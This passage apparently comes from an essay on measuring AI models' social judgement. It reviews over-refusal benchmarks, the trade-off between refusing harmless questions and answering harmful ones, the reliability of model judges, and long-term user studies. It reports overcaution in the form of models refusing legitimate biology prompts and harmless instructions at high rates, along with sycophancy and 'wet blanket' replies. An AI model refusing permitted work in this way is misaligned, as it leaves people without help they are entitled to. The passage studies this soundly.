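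A test's result depends on what counts as a refusal. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) searched replies for typical refusal phrases because a safety classifier will label a needless refusal "safe". Searching for phrases works for stock wording but can miss a polite change of subject. In *RefusalBench* (2026), a test using prompts about biological research, models refused 30 per cent of the time. Counting partial answers and missing replies as well raised the figure to 47 per cent. Some of the prompts were risky, but three models refused more than half of the ones written to be legitimate.

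Current models do well on the older tests of whether they refuse harmless requests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) ran six models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on prompts from ten sets in August 2026 and found that the classic over-refusal sets leave little room to tell models apart. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) used newly generated questions instead, and measured both refusals of harmless questions and unsafe replies to harmful ones.

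| Model | Harmless questions refused | Harmful requests answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 0.0% | 44.5% |
| Grok 4 | 0.4% | 31.4% |
| Claude 4.5 | 3.2% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o | 3.9% | 32.0% |
| GPT-5 | 7.2% | 3.1% |
| Claude 3.5 | 32.2% | 0.7% |

Either column alone would be misleading, since Gemini 3 has a perfect score in one and the worst in the other. Deniz and colleagues conclude that current training can't fully separate the two kinds of refusal. But Claude 4.5 did better than GPT-4o on both measures, so the trade-off isn't fixed. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found no correlation between the two errors across 72 models. Over-refusal was rare in that study, though Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5 per cent of the harmless instructions.

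Averaging different tests can also hide what a developer needs to know. Deniz and colleagues found almost no relation between their own ranking and an established safety ranking that combined tests of whether models refuse harmful requests with tests of whether their output contains harmful language. When they kept only the refusal tests, the two rankings agreed fairly well. A single "manners score" that combined tact, humour and discretion would probably have the same problem.

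Refusals may also come from a separate filter rather than the model. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 very rarely refused harmless requests on subjects such as users' wellbeing. It said its filters for the later Fable 5.1 would still block some harmless requests, mainly as a precaution against cyberattacks. Jordan counted filter blocks separately, which makes sense for a developer, who would fix a filter and a model in different ways, but a user whose request fails may not care which was responsible.

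None of this shows whether a model will tease Tom. A chatbot could answer every question about killing computer processes and still respond to a request for a rude limerick with a kind verse about friendship. Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 5 comes a little closer, because it tracks "wet blanket" responses separately from sycophancy and over-refusal. A test of social norms needs many more items where the only risk is a social mistake.

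### Letting a model judge manners

Human raters are slow and expensive, so most of these researchers used a language model as the judge. Such judges are good at simple decisions. In *SSP-Bench*, two people and the automatic label agreed on 99 per cent of 200 over-refusal items. Jordan labelled 100 replies by hand and compared the labels with those of two model judges. On the replies where the two judges agreed with each other, Jordan agreed with them 91 per cent of the time.

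A refusal is much easier to recognise than a condescending reply. There is little direct evidence on how well models judge manners, apart from small checks such as the one in LoSoNA, where the judge was given the norm to look for. A model judging ordinary conversation has to identify the norm first, and may make the same mistake as the model it is judging.

Using the survey of 90 societies, Eriksson and colleagues found that GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had trouble ranking societies by strictness on largely the same scenarios, with correlations of 0.70 to 0.77 between the models' accuracy. Using a judge from another company therefore offers only limited protection against shared errors. Some of the overlap may come from the survey, since no model can predict differences between countries that are mostly noise.

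A judge that shares a model's blind spots can distort a test result. Suppose people from the group find 20 of a model's 100 replies inappropriate. Two judges each wrongly flag four appropriate replies, but one shares the model's blind spots and catches fewer of the 20 inappropriate ones, so it reports a lower total.

| | Judge with different blind spots | Judge with the same blind spots |
|---|---|---|
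| Bad replies caught | 16 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Inappropriate replies reported | 20% | 12% |
| Agreement with people | 92% | 84% |
| Kappa | 0.75 | 0.41 |

The second judge makes the model look much better than it is, yet it agrees with people 84 per cent of the time, largely because most replies are fine. A developer should therefore report how many bad replies a judge catches as well as how often it agrees with people. The developer should also compare that agreement with how often the raters agree with one another, since a judge can't do much better than that.

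For the retirement cards, people from the office could rate all 40 lines in an afternoon, so the employer wouldn't need a model as judge. A company with millions of conversations will need one. It could have people rate a random sample from each community and compare the judge's ratings with theirs separately for each community, because a judge that works well for American offices may fail on a forum of Danish teenagers. The sample should include replies that the judge passed, so that people can find the problems it missed.

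### Three weeks of the same joke

All these tests cover a single reply or a short conversation, so raters don't see the longer history between the user and the assistant. If an assistant greets a user every morning with a joke about the printer, raters who see any one of those mornings might call the joke charming, while the user is sick of it by the third week. Familiarity can also make a reply more acceptable, as when a nickname that would have been rude on the first day has become a private joke.

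Giving raters the whole record would help, but few people would want strangers to read months of their conversations, and the record doesn't show what happened outside the chat. For example, a user may have stopped confiding in a friend because the assistant was always available and would discuss the same subject as often as the user liked, even though each of its replies could have been kind.

A better test would randomly assign volunteers to different versions of an assistant for several weeks and ask them periodically whether they still welcomed it. The researchers would need to keep questioning people who stopped using the assistant, because those who continue are probably the ones who like how it behaves. They should also ask how users get along with friends and family, since a user may be very happy with an assistant that makes them less pleasant to be around. Such a study would be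 slow, and the developer might replace the model before it ended.
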